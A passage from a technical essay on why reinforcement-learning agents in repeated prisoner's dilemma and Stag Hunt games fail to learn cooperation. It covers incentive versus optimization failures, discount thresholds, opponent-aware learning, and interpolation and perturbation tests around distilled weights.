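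Distilling students from other teachers would show how much the weights vary with the policy. The teachers must give different action probabilities in at least some training situations. Plain distillation uses nothing else about them, so teachers with the same probabilities there would produce the same student from the same initial weights and data. Suitable teachers are tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a version of tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in twenty. Always-defect still earns a return of only 15.8 against this last teacher.

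If the RL networks fall within the range of the students, experiments near the distilled weights become much better evidence about RL. If they consistently fall outside it, the researcher should repeat those experiments at the RL weights. The modified method may itself affect the weights in a distinctive way, so it would be useful to check the result using a second method with a different modification. If the two methods' networks differ from each other as much as they differ from the students, there may be no single typical kind of cooperative weights to compare with.

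A partial check is possible even when no RL method has produced cooperation. Lehman and Stanley trained some students to match their teacher's internal representation as well as the desired output, which reduced forgetting in three of the four suitable Picbreeder tasks. A researcher could train cooperative students with and without the representation requirement and repeat the neighbourhood experiments on both. If the results differ while the policies match, experiments on one kind of student can't substitute for experiments on RL's own weights.

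## Incentive failure and optimization failure in repeated games

A researcher doesn't need to know whether distilled weights are typical to calculate how much an agent would gain by deviating from the distilled policy. The calculation helps distinguish between two explanations for mutual defection. Either the agents had an incentive to deviate from cooperation, or they had no such incentive and training still failed to reach it.

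### Defining the two failures

Let $V(\pi',\pi)$ be the return of an agent that plays $\pi'$ against a partner that plays $\pi$. The gain from leaving a policy $\pi$, when the partner keeps to it, is

$$G(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\pi)-V(\pi,\pi).$$

$G$ is never negative, because $\pi'$ can be $\pi$ itself. If $G$ is zero, $\pi$ is a best response to itself, and two copies of it form a Nash equilibrium.

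An incentive failure occurs when training does not settle on cooperation because an agent gets more reward by deviating from it. In the clearest case, $G$ is positive for every cooperative policy the network can represent. An optimization failure occurs when training fails to reach a cooperative policy for which $G$ is zero.

The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates in the first round and whenever both players made the same move in the previous round.

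| Policy | Return with its own copy | Highest return against it | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Pavlov | 30 | 31.1 | 1.1 |
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Always-defect | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Always-defect does best against Pavlov, because Pavlov cooperates again after every round of mutual defection and the defector alternately earns 5 and 1. If a researcher distils Pavlov into the network and the agents abandon it during RL, they have simply followed their reward. If they abandoned grim trigger in the same way, that would need another explanation. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium (last row), so an agent that has arrived there can't gain by leaving on its own.

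In larger games nobody can check every alternative policy, but a single profitable one is enough to prove that $G$ is positive. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) gives an example in a game called Coins. Two players move around a small grid and earn a point for each coin they pick up. When a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. A network trained on the sum of both players' rewards averaged 68 points against its own copy. A selfishly trained network averaged 109 against the same cooperator, so the gain from abandoning cooperation was at least 41 points.

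Lerer and Peysakhovich also built a conditional policy, which cooperates until its partner has gained too much by defecting and then plays selfishly for a while. Against this policy, the selfish network earned 32 points and the cooperative one 65. Whether cooperation earns more than selfishness therefore depends on how the partner responds to defection, as well as on the rules of Coins. Distillation from error-free games fails to copy this part of a policy.

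### The discount thresholds

Whether tit-for-tat is a best response to itself depends on how much the agents value later rewards. A tit-for-tat partner repeats the agent's last move, so in any round the partner is about to do one of two things, and an agent can do no better than to respond to each in a fixed way. That leaves three possible sequences of rewards from the start of the game. The agent can cooperate forever and earn $R, R, R, \dots$, defect forever and earn $T, P, P, \dots$, or alternate between defecting and cooperating and earn $T, S, T, S, \dots$

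Cooperating does at least as well as permanent defection if

$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma}\ge T+\frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}=\frac12 ,$$

and at least as well as alternation if

$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma}\ge \frac{T+\gamma S}{1-\gamma^2}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma\ge\frac{T-R}{R-S}=\frac23 .$$

| Discount factor | Cooperate forever | Defect forever | Alternate |
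|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, tit-for-tat passes both tests. At 0.6, an agent playing against tit-for-tat does better by alternating between defection and cooperation, so tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium, and RL moving away from it is not an optimization failure. A researcher who compared tit-for-tat only with always-defect would wrongly conclude that it is an equilibrium at 0.6, because cooperating earns 7.5 and always defecting earns 6.5.

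Cooperation can still be an equilibrium at 0.6 if both agents play grim trigger. Grim trigger never cooperates again once its partner has defected, so alternation earns less against it than permanent defection does, and only the threshold of 1/2 applies. A single run at 0.6 can therefore show both failures. The agents leave tit-for-tat because alternation earns more, which is an incentive failure, and they never find the grim-trigger equilibrium, which is an optimization failure.

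When the discount factor is below 1/2, no policy can sustain permanent cooperation. A partner's harshest punishment is to defect forever, and an agent that defects first still gets $T$ once and at least $P$ in every later round. If the goal is permanent cooperation, an RL failure at a discount factor of 0.4 is therefore purely an incentive failure.

These numbers depend on the payoffs. With the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, or those of Meulemans and colleagues, both thresholds are 1/2, and tit-for-tat is an equilibrium whenever grim trigger is. Occasional wrong moves have less effect than the choice of payoffs. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) derives the grim-trigger threshold for agents that sometimes move at random. By that formula, if 1% of moves go wrong, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.51 with the payoffs used here.

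The way a game ends also changes the incentives. If it stops with a probability of 0.05 after each round, the agents value later rewards as they would with a discount factor of 0.95. If it stops after a fixed number of rounds and the agents can see the round number, each agent gets a higher reward by defecting in the last round, whatever the other does. Since both will defect in the last round, defecting is also better in the round before, and so on back to the first.

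Raising the discount factor can remove an incentive failure, but it can also make training harder. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran into this problem in a two-player version of the video game Pong. The threat of selfish play could influence only a learner with a high enough discount factor, and their training algorithm was unstable at discount factors that high.

### When the gradient leads away from a good equilibrium

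With a discount factor of 0.9, two tit-for-tat players have no reason to change strategy. RL can still fail to find this pair of strategies, even when it correctly follows each agent's incentive at every step.

Two agents with small random weights start out choosing between cooperation and defection almost uniformly at random. Against such an opponent, defecting earns 3 per round on average and cooperating earns 1.5, so the correct gradient leads toward defection.

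For cooperation to pay, the partner has to respond to it. Let $q$ be the partner's present chance of cooperating. The agent expects $3q$ this round if it cooperates and $1+4q$ if it defects, so cooperating costs it $1+q$. Suppose that the agent will otherwise defect, and that cooperating once raises the partner's next chance of cooperating by $\Delta$. The agent then earns an extra $4\Delta$ in the next round, which is worth $3.6\Delta$ now. Cooperating once pays only if

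$$\Delta>\frac{1+q}{3.6}.$$

When $q$ is 0.5, the partner's response must exceed a threshold of about 0.42. The threshold falls to 0.28 if the partner hardly ever cooperates and rises to 0.56 if it nearly always does. An agent that will cooperate or defect with equal probability in the next round gains slightly less from a cooperative partner, so 3.6 falls to 3.15 and the threshold at $q=0.5$ rises to 0.48. A tit-for-tat partner has a response of 1, while an untrained partner whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 typically has a response of a few hundredths.

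Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, found a similar threshold in a simpler game without discounting. Cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives the other player $b$. A policy consists of two numbers, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperates and the chance after it defects, and the difference between them is the partner's response $r$. Both parts of an agent's gradient contain the factor

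$$b\,r-c ,$$

so the agent gains from cooperating more, in either situation, exactly when its partner's response exceeds $c/b$. The cost of cooperating is the same in every round of this game. In the running example it depends on $q$, because the temptation to exploit a cooperator, 2, is larger than the loss from cooperating with a defector, 1.

A failure of this kind can reasonably be classified as an optimization failure or an incentive failure. By the definitions above, it is an optimization failure, because training missed a cooperative equilibrium in which each agent would earn 30 instead of 10 and neither would gain by leaving. It could also be called an incentive failure, because at every step of training the agent earned more by defecting against the partner it actually had, and at the end it still can't gain by cooperating alone.

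The label affects what a researcher tries next. "Optimization failure" suggests a more accurate gradient or a longer run, but two agents with exact gradients would only reach mutual defection more reliably. "Incentive failure" suggests changing the payoffs, although they already support cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues call the underlying difficulty equilibrium selection. A game can have many equilibria, and converging to one does not guarantee that it is a good one. It is therefore best to report separately whether cooperation is an equilibrium and which way the gradient points from the starting weights.

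Part of the trouble is that policy-gradient agents change their policies in small steps. Suppose instead that an agent chooses between two complete policies, tit-for-tat and always-defect, against a partner that plays tit-for-tat with probability $x$ and always-defect otherwise. Tit-for-tat earns $9+21x$ and always-defect earns $10+4x$, so tit-for-tat is better once $x$ exceeds 1/17, about 6%. Lerer and Peysakhovich use similar reasoning to explain why cooperation appears more readily in models of evolution. A few tit-for-tat mutants among defectors lose one round to each defector but gain a great deal when they meet one another. A learner that starts from coin-tossing and adjusts its probabilities gradually never switches to a complete tit-for-tat policy in one step.

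### Stable equilibria and neutral drift

Suppose that training does arrive near a cooperative equilibrium. Whether it stays there depends on the gradients nearby. Write $\phi$ for the two agents' parameters together and $v(\phi)$ for their two gradients together, each taken on the agent's own return. A Nash equilibrium $\phi^*$ is stable if

$$\langle v(\phi),\,\phi-\phi^*\rangle<0$$

for every other $\phi$ close enough to it. The angle brackets are a dot product, and the condition means that the joint update always has a component back toward $\phi^*$. Giannou and colleagues proved in 2022 that policy gradient converges locally to equilibria with a somewhat stronger property. The pull toward $\phi^*$ has to grow with distance, so that the dot product is at most $-\mu\|\phi-\phi^*\|^2$ for some positive $\mu$. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent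 Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, restate the result. If the run starts close enough to such an equilibrium, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, it converges with probability 1.

Tit-for-tat doesn't satisfy either condition. The conditions have to apply to the five probabilities, because tit-for-tat requires infinitely large weights in the five-weight network. If both agents begin to forgive some defections but still cooperate at the start and after CC, neither ever defects, so the change doesn't affect the returns. The gradient for the changed probabilities is therefore zero, and nothing returns them to their tit-for-tat values.

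In a strict equilibrium, each policy is the only best response to the other, so an agent that changes its policy lowers its own payoff. Two tit-for-tat players are not in a strict equilibrium, because always cooperating also earns 30 against tit-for-tat. In neutral drift, changes that don't lower an agent's payoff accumulate. This can happen because the updates are noisy or because a larger network uses the same weights in several situations.

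Drift does no harm until the agents forgive too often. An agent that defects once against a cooperating partner gains 2 immediately. If the partner forgives with probability $s$, the agent loses $2.7(1-s)$ in the next round. Defecting therefore increases its total return once $s$ exceeds 7/27, or about 26%. Up to that threshold, every pair of equally forgiving players is in equilibrium and earns 30 each, so a researcher could not tell from the scores that a pair was approaching it. Above the threshold, the gradient after CC points toward defection.

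In error-free play, always-defect isn't strict either, because CC never occurs and an agent could change its response to it without affecting its payoff. Small errors make always-defect strict, but not tit-for-tat. If 1% of moves go wrong, every situation sometimes occurs, and an agent facing always-defect earns less if it cooperates in any of them. Against a tit-for-tat partner with the same error rate, an agent that tries to cooperate in every round earns 29.6, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat. Errors therefore give agents a reason to return to always-defect, but they also give two tit-for-tat players a reason to become more forgiving. The drift is then no longer neutral and leads toward the limit.

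This also explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Meulemans and colleagues describe mutual tit-for-tat as a Nash equilibrium, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich write that it is not an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium only requires that neither agent can gain by changing its policy at the start of the game. A perfect equilibrium also requires that neither can gain by changing its policy in situations the two policies never reach. After DD, for example, a tit-for-tat player keeps defecting and earns 10, but it could earn 27 by cooperating, because its partner would reciprocate from the next round on. Mutual tit-for-tat is therefore a Nash equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.9, but not a perfect one.

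I have found no experiment that isolates neutral drift in a pair of policy-gradient agents. The nearest evidence comes from Wolfe and Plotkin, who studied whole populations. In their game, generous tit-for-tat almost always reciprocates cooperation and forgives just often enough to bring its response down to $c/b$, so an opponent earns the same whatever it does. When all agents learned at the same rate, a population playing this strategy provably could not return to it after a slight increase in forgiveness, and in simulations the population went on to universal defection.

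### How often ordinary policy gradient reaches cooperation

Local convergence doesn't establish how many starting points lie in the cooperative basin of attraction, so researchers have measured basins by experiment. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested policy gradient under favourable conditions. Their agents remembered one round and began each game as if both had just cooperated, and the game had a 5% chance of ending after each round. Lerer and Peysakhovich varied the temptation to defect and found that cooperation emerged reliably only when cooperating was the better move whatever the partner did, in which case the game was no longer a dilemma. They note that grim trigger and Pavlov were both equilibria of the repeated game, so the failures to cooperate were optimization failures when classified by destination.

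A Stag Hunt is a cleaner example because it has no temptation to exploit a cooperator. Each agent's best reply is to match the other's action. Shcherbinin and colleagues started two agents from each point of a 21-by-21 grid, with one axis for each agent's probability of cooperating. Ordinary policy gradient reached mutual cooperation from 27.0% of the points, even though neither agent would have gained by leaving that outcome.

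The 27% is the cooperative basin's share of an evenly spaced grid of policies, but neural networks don't start evenly spread over that grid. Small random weights put almost every run near the middle, where both agents choose their actions with about equal probability. If the middle lies well inside one basin, nearly all the runs will end in the same way. If that basin is not the cooperative one, reachability could be close to zero even though the cooperative basin covers 27% of the grid.

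### Learning that takes the partner's learning into account

Each step of ordinary policy gradient treats the partner as fixed. Opponent-aware learning drops this assumption. In the method of Foerster and colleagues, known as LOLA, an agent estimates its return after the partner's next update. With $\theta_1$ for the agent's weights, $\theta_2$ for the partner's, and $\eta$ for the partner's step size,

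$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\ \theta_2+\eta\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2\big)\;\approx\;V_1+\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2 .$$

The added term is large when the partner's next update also helps the agent. The agent can influence that update because the partner's gradient depends on how the agent plays. If the agent rewards cooperation now, the partner learns to cooperate more.

Shcherbinin and colleagues tested a later method, Meta-MAPG, which accounts for several future updates. It adds two corrections to the ordinary gradient, one for how the agent's current policy affects its own later learning and one for how it affects the partner's learning. They ran each version with the same 100 random seeds and counted the runs that ended in cooperation. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

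| Update rule | Stag Hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% (19–36) | 8% (4–15) |
| With the own-learning correction | 27% (19–36) | 8% (4–15) |
| With the partner-learning correction | 42% (33–52) | 32% (24–42) |
| With both | 42% (33–52) | 37% (28–47) |

On the grid, the full method enlarged the cooperative basin of the Stag Hunt from 27.0% to 42.6%, and a much stronger correction raised it to 62.8%. Ordinary policy gradient with steps of matching size reached only 27.2%, so the whole gain comes from anticipating the partner rather than from larger steps.

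The partner-learning correction is usually nonzero at a Nash equilibrium, so agents that keep using it may settle slightly away from the equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues also tried gradually removing the correction during training. In the Stag Hunt, agents trained this way cooperated in 42.5% of 80 runs, compared with 41.25% when the correction stayed on, so removing it did not measurably reduce cooperation.

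Every row of the table used the same payoffs, which is good evidence that the payoffs did not rule out cooperation. Someone who classifies failures by their route could reply that the correction changes what each agent maximises. An ordinary agent maximises its return against its partner as it is now, while an opponent-aware agent maximises its return against the partner its own behaviour will help to produce. On that view, the new method improves the incentive as well as the route.

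The results for neural networks are much weaker. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all 25 runs of every version that Shcherbinin and colleagues tried ended in defection. They attribute this to a short game without memory. If so, the networks could not reciprocate, and the result is not evidence about basins. In Overcooked, a cooking game that requires teamwork, most runs of every version scored zero. Ordinary learning succeeded in four of 25 runs, and the partner-learning correction produced one run with a very high score.

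Meulemans and colleagues instead train an agent that plays a long series of games against ordinary learners and updates its policy only at the end of the series. The ordinary learners update their policies between games, and the agent can remember earlier games, so it can observe how its partners learn. An ordinary learner averages over a batch of $B$ games played in parallel, so a single move has only about $1/B$ of the influence on the learner's next update, but that update affects all $B$ of the games that follow. The method weights later rewards to account for this. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in standard social dilemmas, including one that requires long sequences of coordinated moves.

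### Other changes that move the basins

Agents can also learn to cooperate without anticipating each other's learning. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated populations of 2,500 agents, each following the gradient of its average payoff against all the others. The starting policies were spread evenly over the possible range, and the cost of cooperating was half the benefit. When all the agents learned at the same rate, the population ended in always-defect. When their rates varied widely around the same average, it ended in generous tit-for-tat.

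In both populations, forgiveness collapsed first. The slow learners in the mixed population were still responding strongly to cooperation at that point, which eventually made cooperation advantageous for the others. Varied rates also made cooperation more robust. When Wolfe and Plotkin displaced random groups of agents from generous tit-for-tat in 500 simulations, strong reciprocity always returned, but with uniform rates it never did. The pair in the running example has no such population. Random noise in the updates also rescued cooperation in a large population with uniform rates, but two noisy learners alone still ended in mutual defection.

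Starting values can matter just as much for Q-learning, where an agent stores an estimated return for each move in each situation and usually chooses the move with the higher estimate. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that such agents can switch from always defecting to playing Pavlov. The proof assumes that both players use the same table of estimates and that some of the estimates for cooperating start out optimistically high.

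At first both players defect, and the estimate for defecting after DD falls toward its true, low value. When it drops below the estimate for cooperating after DD, both players switch to cooperating at the same time, because they share a table, and they reach CC. They still defect after CC, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection until the estimate for defecting after CC also falls below the estimate for cooperating. From then on they cooperate after both CC and DD, which is the Pavlov strategy.

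Without random exploration, this always happens if the starting estimates lie within certain limits. With a little exploration and small learning steps, it happens with high probability. In the experiments, with a discount factor of 0.6, cooperation disappeared when the exploration rate reached 0.2. Networks trained by deep Q-learning also went from always-defect to Pavlov after practising against a random player, but by a different route. They first began cooperating after CD, then after DD and CC, and only later went back to defecting after CD.

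The shared table matters to the result because it makes both copies switch to cooperation after DD at the same time, so each earns 3. An agent that switched alone would earn 0, since its partner would still be defecting. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the main limitation of their proof, though they cite simulations in which separate learners also mostly play Pavlov. The payoffs also matter, because Pavlov is an equilibrium only if the discount factor exceeds $(T-R)/(R-P)$. This threshold is 1 in the running example, so Pavlov is not an equilibrium there for any discount factor below 1.

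Martucci and colleagues studied how fast agents act on what they have learned. Each agent keeps its policy fixed for a batch of rounds, estimates the return of each move, and then shifts the estimates that guide its play a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the new ones. To keep the mathematics manageable, the researchers let the agents distinguish only two situations: both players cooperated in the last round, or at least one defected. Each agent therefore has four possible policies, apart from a fixed rate of random moves. In the range of discount factors studied, two of these policies, grim trigger and always-defect, each form an equilibrium when both players use it.

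If the agents adopt the new estimates completely, they end in grim trigger with probability 1/4. For slower updating, Martucci and colleagues prove only that the probability lies between 1/16 and 3/4 for every value of $\alpha$. The equilibria do not depend on $\alpha$, so the speed of updating changes how often the agents reach cooperation, not whether it is an equilibrium.

Slow updating favours the equilibrium whose policy offers the larger gain to an agent that switches to it. Suppose one agent starts with grim trigger and the other with always-defect. Each would gain by switching to the other's policy, and the first to switch decides the outcome. With the payoffs of the running example and very little random play, the defector would gain 16 by switching and the grim-trigger player would gain 1. The two outcomes are equally likely with complete updates, but the formula for very slow updates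 gives grim trigger a probability of about 97%. With other payoffs, slowing the updates can favour defection.

These bounds apply to four policies and one learning rule, and no comparable formula exists for policy gradient in the five-weight network. Martucci and colleagues cite a proof that several learning methods, including gradient-based ones, converge locally to strict equilibria of repeated games when players have limited memory. That work leaves the size of the basins an open problem.

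## Interpolation and perturbation around the distilled weights

Researchers can gather some evidence about why an RL run did not learn to cooperate without any further training. A researcher who has saved the defecting agent's weights can evaluate networks between those weights and the distilled weights (interpolation), or networks in a small region around the distilled weights (perturbation). Both methods measure parts of the return landscape, the function that gives the return for each setting of the weights.

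### The straight line between two networks

Let $\theta_{RL}$ be the weights at which the RL run ended and $\theta_D$ the distilled weights. The networks on the line between them are

$$\theta(a)=(1-a)\,\theta_{RL}+a\,\theta_D,\qquad 0\le a\le 1 .$$

The researcher loads $\theta(a)$ into the agent's code for perhaps 21 evenly spaced values of $a$ and measures the return at each. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2019) used this method on agents with no partner, and its examples include the three most important shapes: a barrier, a plateau and a steady rise.

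In one test, an agent on a 5-by-5 grid could reach a large reward in one corner or a smaller reward in another. Ahmed and colleagues computed the gradient exactly, so there was no sampling noise, yet about 25% of random starts led to the smaller reward. On the line from a poor solution to a good one, the return was flat near both ends and fell into a sharp valley in between. A valley like this suggests that the agent would have to get worse before it could get better, whereas a plateau suggests that the gradient is too small to follow.

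They also studied Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and drew a line from the weights of a poor solution to those of a good one that had started from the same initial weights. When the robot's actions contained a lot of random noise, the return rose steadily along the line, which suggests that a direction of improvement existed but training did not follow it.

### One agent moving, or two

In a game, the curve also depends on what happens to the partner while the agent's weights change. In the five-weight network, always-defect has all its weights at −4.6. Tit-for-tat has weights of 4.6 for the start, CC and DC, and −4.6 for CD and DD, so only three weights change along the line between the two strategies. The table gives the agent's return.

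| $a$ | Both agents move | One moves, partner always defects | One moves, partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always-defect) | 10.3 | 10.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 14.9 |
| 0.5 | 12.8 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 0.75 | 22.3 | 9.3 | 26.0 |
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 29.0 | 9.2 | 29.0 |

At both ends, every intended move has a probability of 0.99. Without errors, the three columns would run from 10 to 30, from 10 to 9 and from 14 to 30.

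When both agents move, the return rises all the way, though it is almost flat over the first quarter of the line. An agent that learns independently doesn't follow this curve, because each of its updates treats the partner as fixed. If it moves alone while the partner keeps defecting, its return falls from the start. Together, the two curves suggest that training failed because of the agents' incentives, whereas a researcher who plotted only the joint curve would probably blame the optimizer.

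No other path through parameter space would lead to a gain either, because always-defect is a best response to itself.

Only the last column shows that, with a tit-for-tat partner, the agent earns more at the cooperative end, so on this line it has no reason to leave cooperation once both agents are there. Suppose instead that the distilled policy always cooperates. Without errors, the joint curve again runs from 10 to 30, but the solo curve runs from 10 to 0 if the partner defects and from 50 to 30 if the partner cooperates. The agent then earns more by defecting whatever its partner does, so incentives alone could explain the failure. With tit-for-tat, the agent has an incentive to defect only if its partner defects, and RL has missed an equilibrium.

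A line contains only a few of the possible policies, so a return that rises toward the cooperative end doesn't prove that cooperation is a best response. Against a tit-for-tat partner at a discount factor of 0.6, the cooperative end earns more than the defecting end, but the alternating policy earns more than either. That policy is not on the line because it defects at the start and cooperates after DC, while the weights for those two cases move together here.

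The researcher should also use the same discount factor as in training. Against an error-free defector, tit-for-tat loses only in the first round. Without discounting, averaging over a very long game makes that loss negligible, and the solo curve looks flat.

### When both curves have a barrier

A barrier on both the joint and the solo curve suggests a problem with the landscape rather than the incentives, but the order of the neurons can also produce such a barrier. For example, versions A and B of the two-neuron tit-for-tat network differ only in this order. The always-defect network has incoming weights of 1 and −1, and both its outgoing weights are −4.6. On the line from always-defect to A, the policies are the same as in the table. On the line to B, the joint return rises to 22.5 halfway, drops to 19.6 at $a=0.7$ and ends at 29.0. The solo return against a defector falls to 5.35 halfway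 and recovers to 9.2.

Both barriers disappear if the researcher swaps B's neurons before drawing the line. *Model Merging* (2026) makes the general point that two networks may be connected even when they appear not to be. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), low-loss straight lines typically require either matched neurons or a shared early part of training. An RL agent and a distilled student usually have neither.

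Matching the neurons isn't always enough. Ahmed and colleagues use the objective

$$f(x,y)=-(1-xy)^2 ,$$

which is the negative squared error of a tiny network with two weights in series, an output of $xy$ and a target of 1. The points $(-0.5,-2)$ and $(-2,-0.5)$ both reach the maximum of 0. On the straight line between them,

$$f=-\big(2.25\,a(1-a)\big)^2 ,$$

which falls to about −0.32 at the midpoint, $(-1.25,-1.25)$. The two maxima look isolated. But every point with $xy=1$ also scores 0, and that curve joins them through $(-1,-1)$ without any loss. A barrier on a straight line therefore doesn't prove that two solutions are separate.

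*Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a way to avoid such barriers by mixing policies instead of weights. With $\mu_1(s)$ and $\mu_2(s)$ for how often policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ visit situation $s$, the mixed policy is

$$\pi_a(\cdot\mid s)=\frac{a\,\mu_1(s)\,\pi_1(\cdot\mid s)+(1-a)\,\mu_2(s)\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s)}{a\,\mu_1(s)+(1-a)\,\mu_2(s)} .$$

If both policies earn at least some return $\lambda$, so does every mixture.

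The mixed policy halfway between always-defect and tit-for-tat, playing a tit-for-tat partner without errors, cooperates in the first round with probability 1/2. If it cooperates, it reaches CC, which only tit-for-tat visits, so it keeps cooperating. If it defects, it reaches situations that only always-defect visits, so it keeps defecting. Its expected return is 22, the average of tit-for-tat's 30 and always-defect's 14. The network at the midpoint between the two sets of weights earns only 17.8, because it also cooperates with probability 1/2 after every round in which its partner cooperated.

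This construction applies to one agent in a fixed environment. That includes an agent whose partner doesn't change, but not two agents that change together. The construction also connects the two policies in Ahmed and colleagues' grid test, so a path between them avoids the valley on the straight line. The flatness around the poor solution may have done more than the valley to keep the agents there.

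### How large a barrier to expect anyway

Independent RL runs often have barriers between them even when they perform equally well, so a barrier means little without a comparison. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots with TD3, an RL algorithm for continuous actions, and interpolated between policies with similar average returns. Lines between policies from different runs crossed large valleys of low return, while lines between policies from the same run typically did not.

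A defecting RL run and a distilled student are at least as independent as two RL runs. The researcher should therefore also measure the barriers between several students that were distilled from the same teacher but started from different random weights. If those barriers are as high as the one between the RL agent and a student, the RL agent's barrier isn't evidence that the region where RL ended is special.

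A straight line with no drop in return is also weak evidence, because training may not follow it. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents that learned several tasks in sequence, and measured the return on the first task along straight lines between saved networks. For two of the four algorithms, SAC and SAC-D, this return dropped sharply and then recovered during training, but stayed close to its value at the saved networks all along the lines. For three of the four algorithms, the dips in average return were larger during training than on the lines.

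### Adding noise to the distilled weights

A line tests only one direction. To test many, the researcher adds random noise to the distilled weights and increases the noise in steps. Noise of a fixed size would affect a network with small weights more than one with large weights, even if their policies were the same. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws a random direction for each layer and scales it to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the size of that layer's weights. It measures a neighbourhood's width as the $\epsilon$ at which half of the perturbed policies no longer solve the task.

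In the five-weight network, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 changes a typical weight by 0.46. A change of that size moves the probability of a correct move from 0.99 to somewhere between about 0.984 and 0.994, so the network still reliably plays tit-for-tat. An $\epsilon$ of 1 changes a typical weight by 4.6, which is enough to lower the probability from 0.99 to 0.5.

At each noise level, the researcher should record the return, the rate of cooperation and the slope of the agent's own return with the partner held fixed. The return alone is ambiguous because a perturbed agent can cooperate less and earn more. For example, an extreme perturbation that sets all five weights to zero lowers the rate of cooperation to one half against both an unconditional cooperator with 1% errors and a tit-for-tat partner. The agent's return rises from 29.9 to about 39.7 against the unconditional cooperator but falls from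 29.0 to 24.2 against the tit-for-tat partner.

The slope can show the same difference without a large perturbation. The table gives the change in the agent's return per unit change in each weight, at the distilled weights with the partner fixed at the same policy.

| Situation | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Start | +0.035 | −0.020 |
| CC | +0.265 | −0.174 |
| CD | +0.023 | −0.002 |
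| DC | +0.070 | −0.002 |
| DD | +0.011 | −0.00002 |

Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both fit the teachers' error-free games and earn about the same when playing their own copies. But cooperating more raises the reward at the tit-for-tat weights and lowers it at the unconditional cooperator's. A negative slope for CC at the distilled weights is direct evidence of an incentive to move away from them.

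For tit-for-tat, the slopes after CD and DD are also positive, which is the pull toward forgiveness that small errors create.

### Telling a maximum from a saddle or a flat region

Ahmed and colleagues developed a test that uses pairs of opposite perturbations. Starting from weights $\theta_0$, they draw a random direction $d$ of length 1, take a step of size $\alpha$ each way and record the two changes in the objective $f$:

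$$\Delta^+=f(\theta_0+\alpha d)-f(\theta_0),\qquad \Delta^-=f(\theta_0-\alpha d)-f(\theta_0).$$

They repeat this for many directions and compare the pairs.

| Pattern | Type of point |
|---|---|
| Both changes negative in every direction | Local maximum |
| Both changes positive in every direction | Local minimum |
| The two changes equal and opposite | Nearly linear slope |
| Both changes close to zero | Nearly flat region |
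| Both positive in some directions, both negative in others | Saddle |

If the objective is roughly quadratic nearby, the pairs also measure the gradient and the curvature along $d$:

$$\Delta^+-\Delta^-=2\alpha\,\nabla f(\theta_0)^{\top}d,\qquad \Delta^++\Delta^-=\alpha^2\,d^{\top}Hd ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives.

In the test on $-(1-xy)^2$ with a step of 0.1, moving from $(-0.5,-2)$ straight across the curve $xy=1$ lowers the objective by about 0.04 in either direction. Moving along the curve's tangent lowers it by less than 0.00001, which shows that the maximum is part of a connected ridge. At $(0,0)$, a step either way along $x=y$ raises the objective by 0.01, and a step either way along $x=-y$ lowers it by 0.01, so this point is a saddle.

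In a game, the researcher has to state whose weights move. If only the agent's weights move, a local maximum is a point where no small change increases the agent's reward. If both copies move together, it is a point where no small shared change increases the reward of both. Always-defect is close to a maximum when only the agent moves but not when both copies do. In the first quarter of the interpolation table, reward falls slightly in the first case and rises slightly in the second.

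The result also depends on how random the actions are. At one poor Hopper solution, 84% of the directions had measurably negative curvature when the policy acted without noise, which suggests a nearby maximum. When the actions were very noisy, nearly all the curvature was too small to measure. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the noise made little difference. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with the action noise used in training.

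In large networks, random directions can miss the only way up. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with a function that is already at its maximum in most directions but can improve in a few:

$$f(u,v)=-\sum_i u_i^2-\sum_j (v_j-2)^2 .$$

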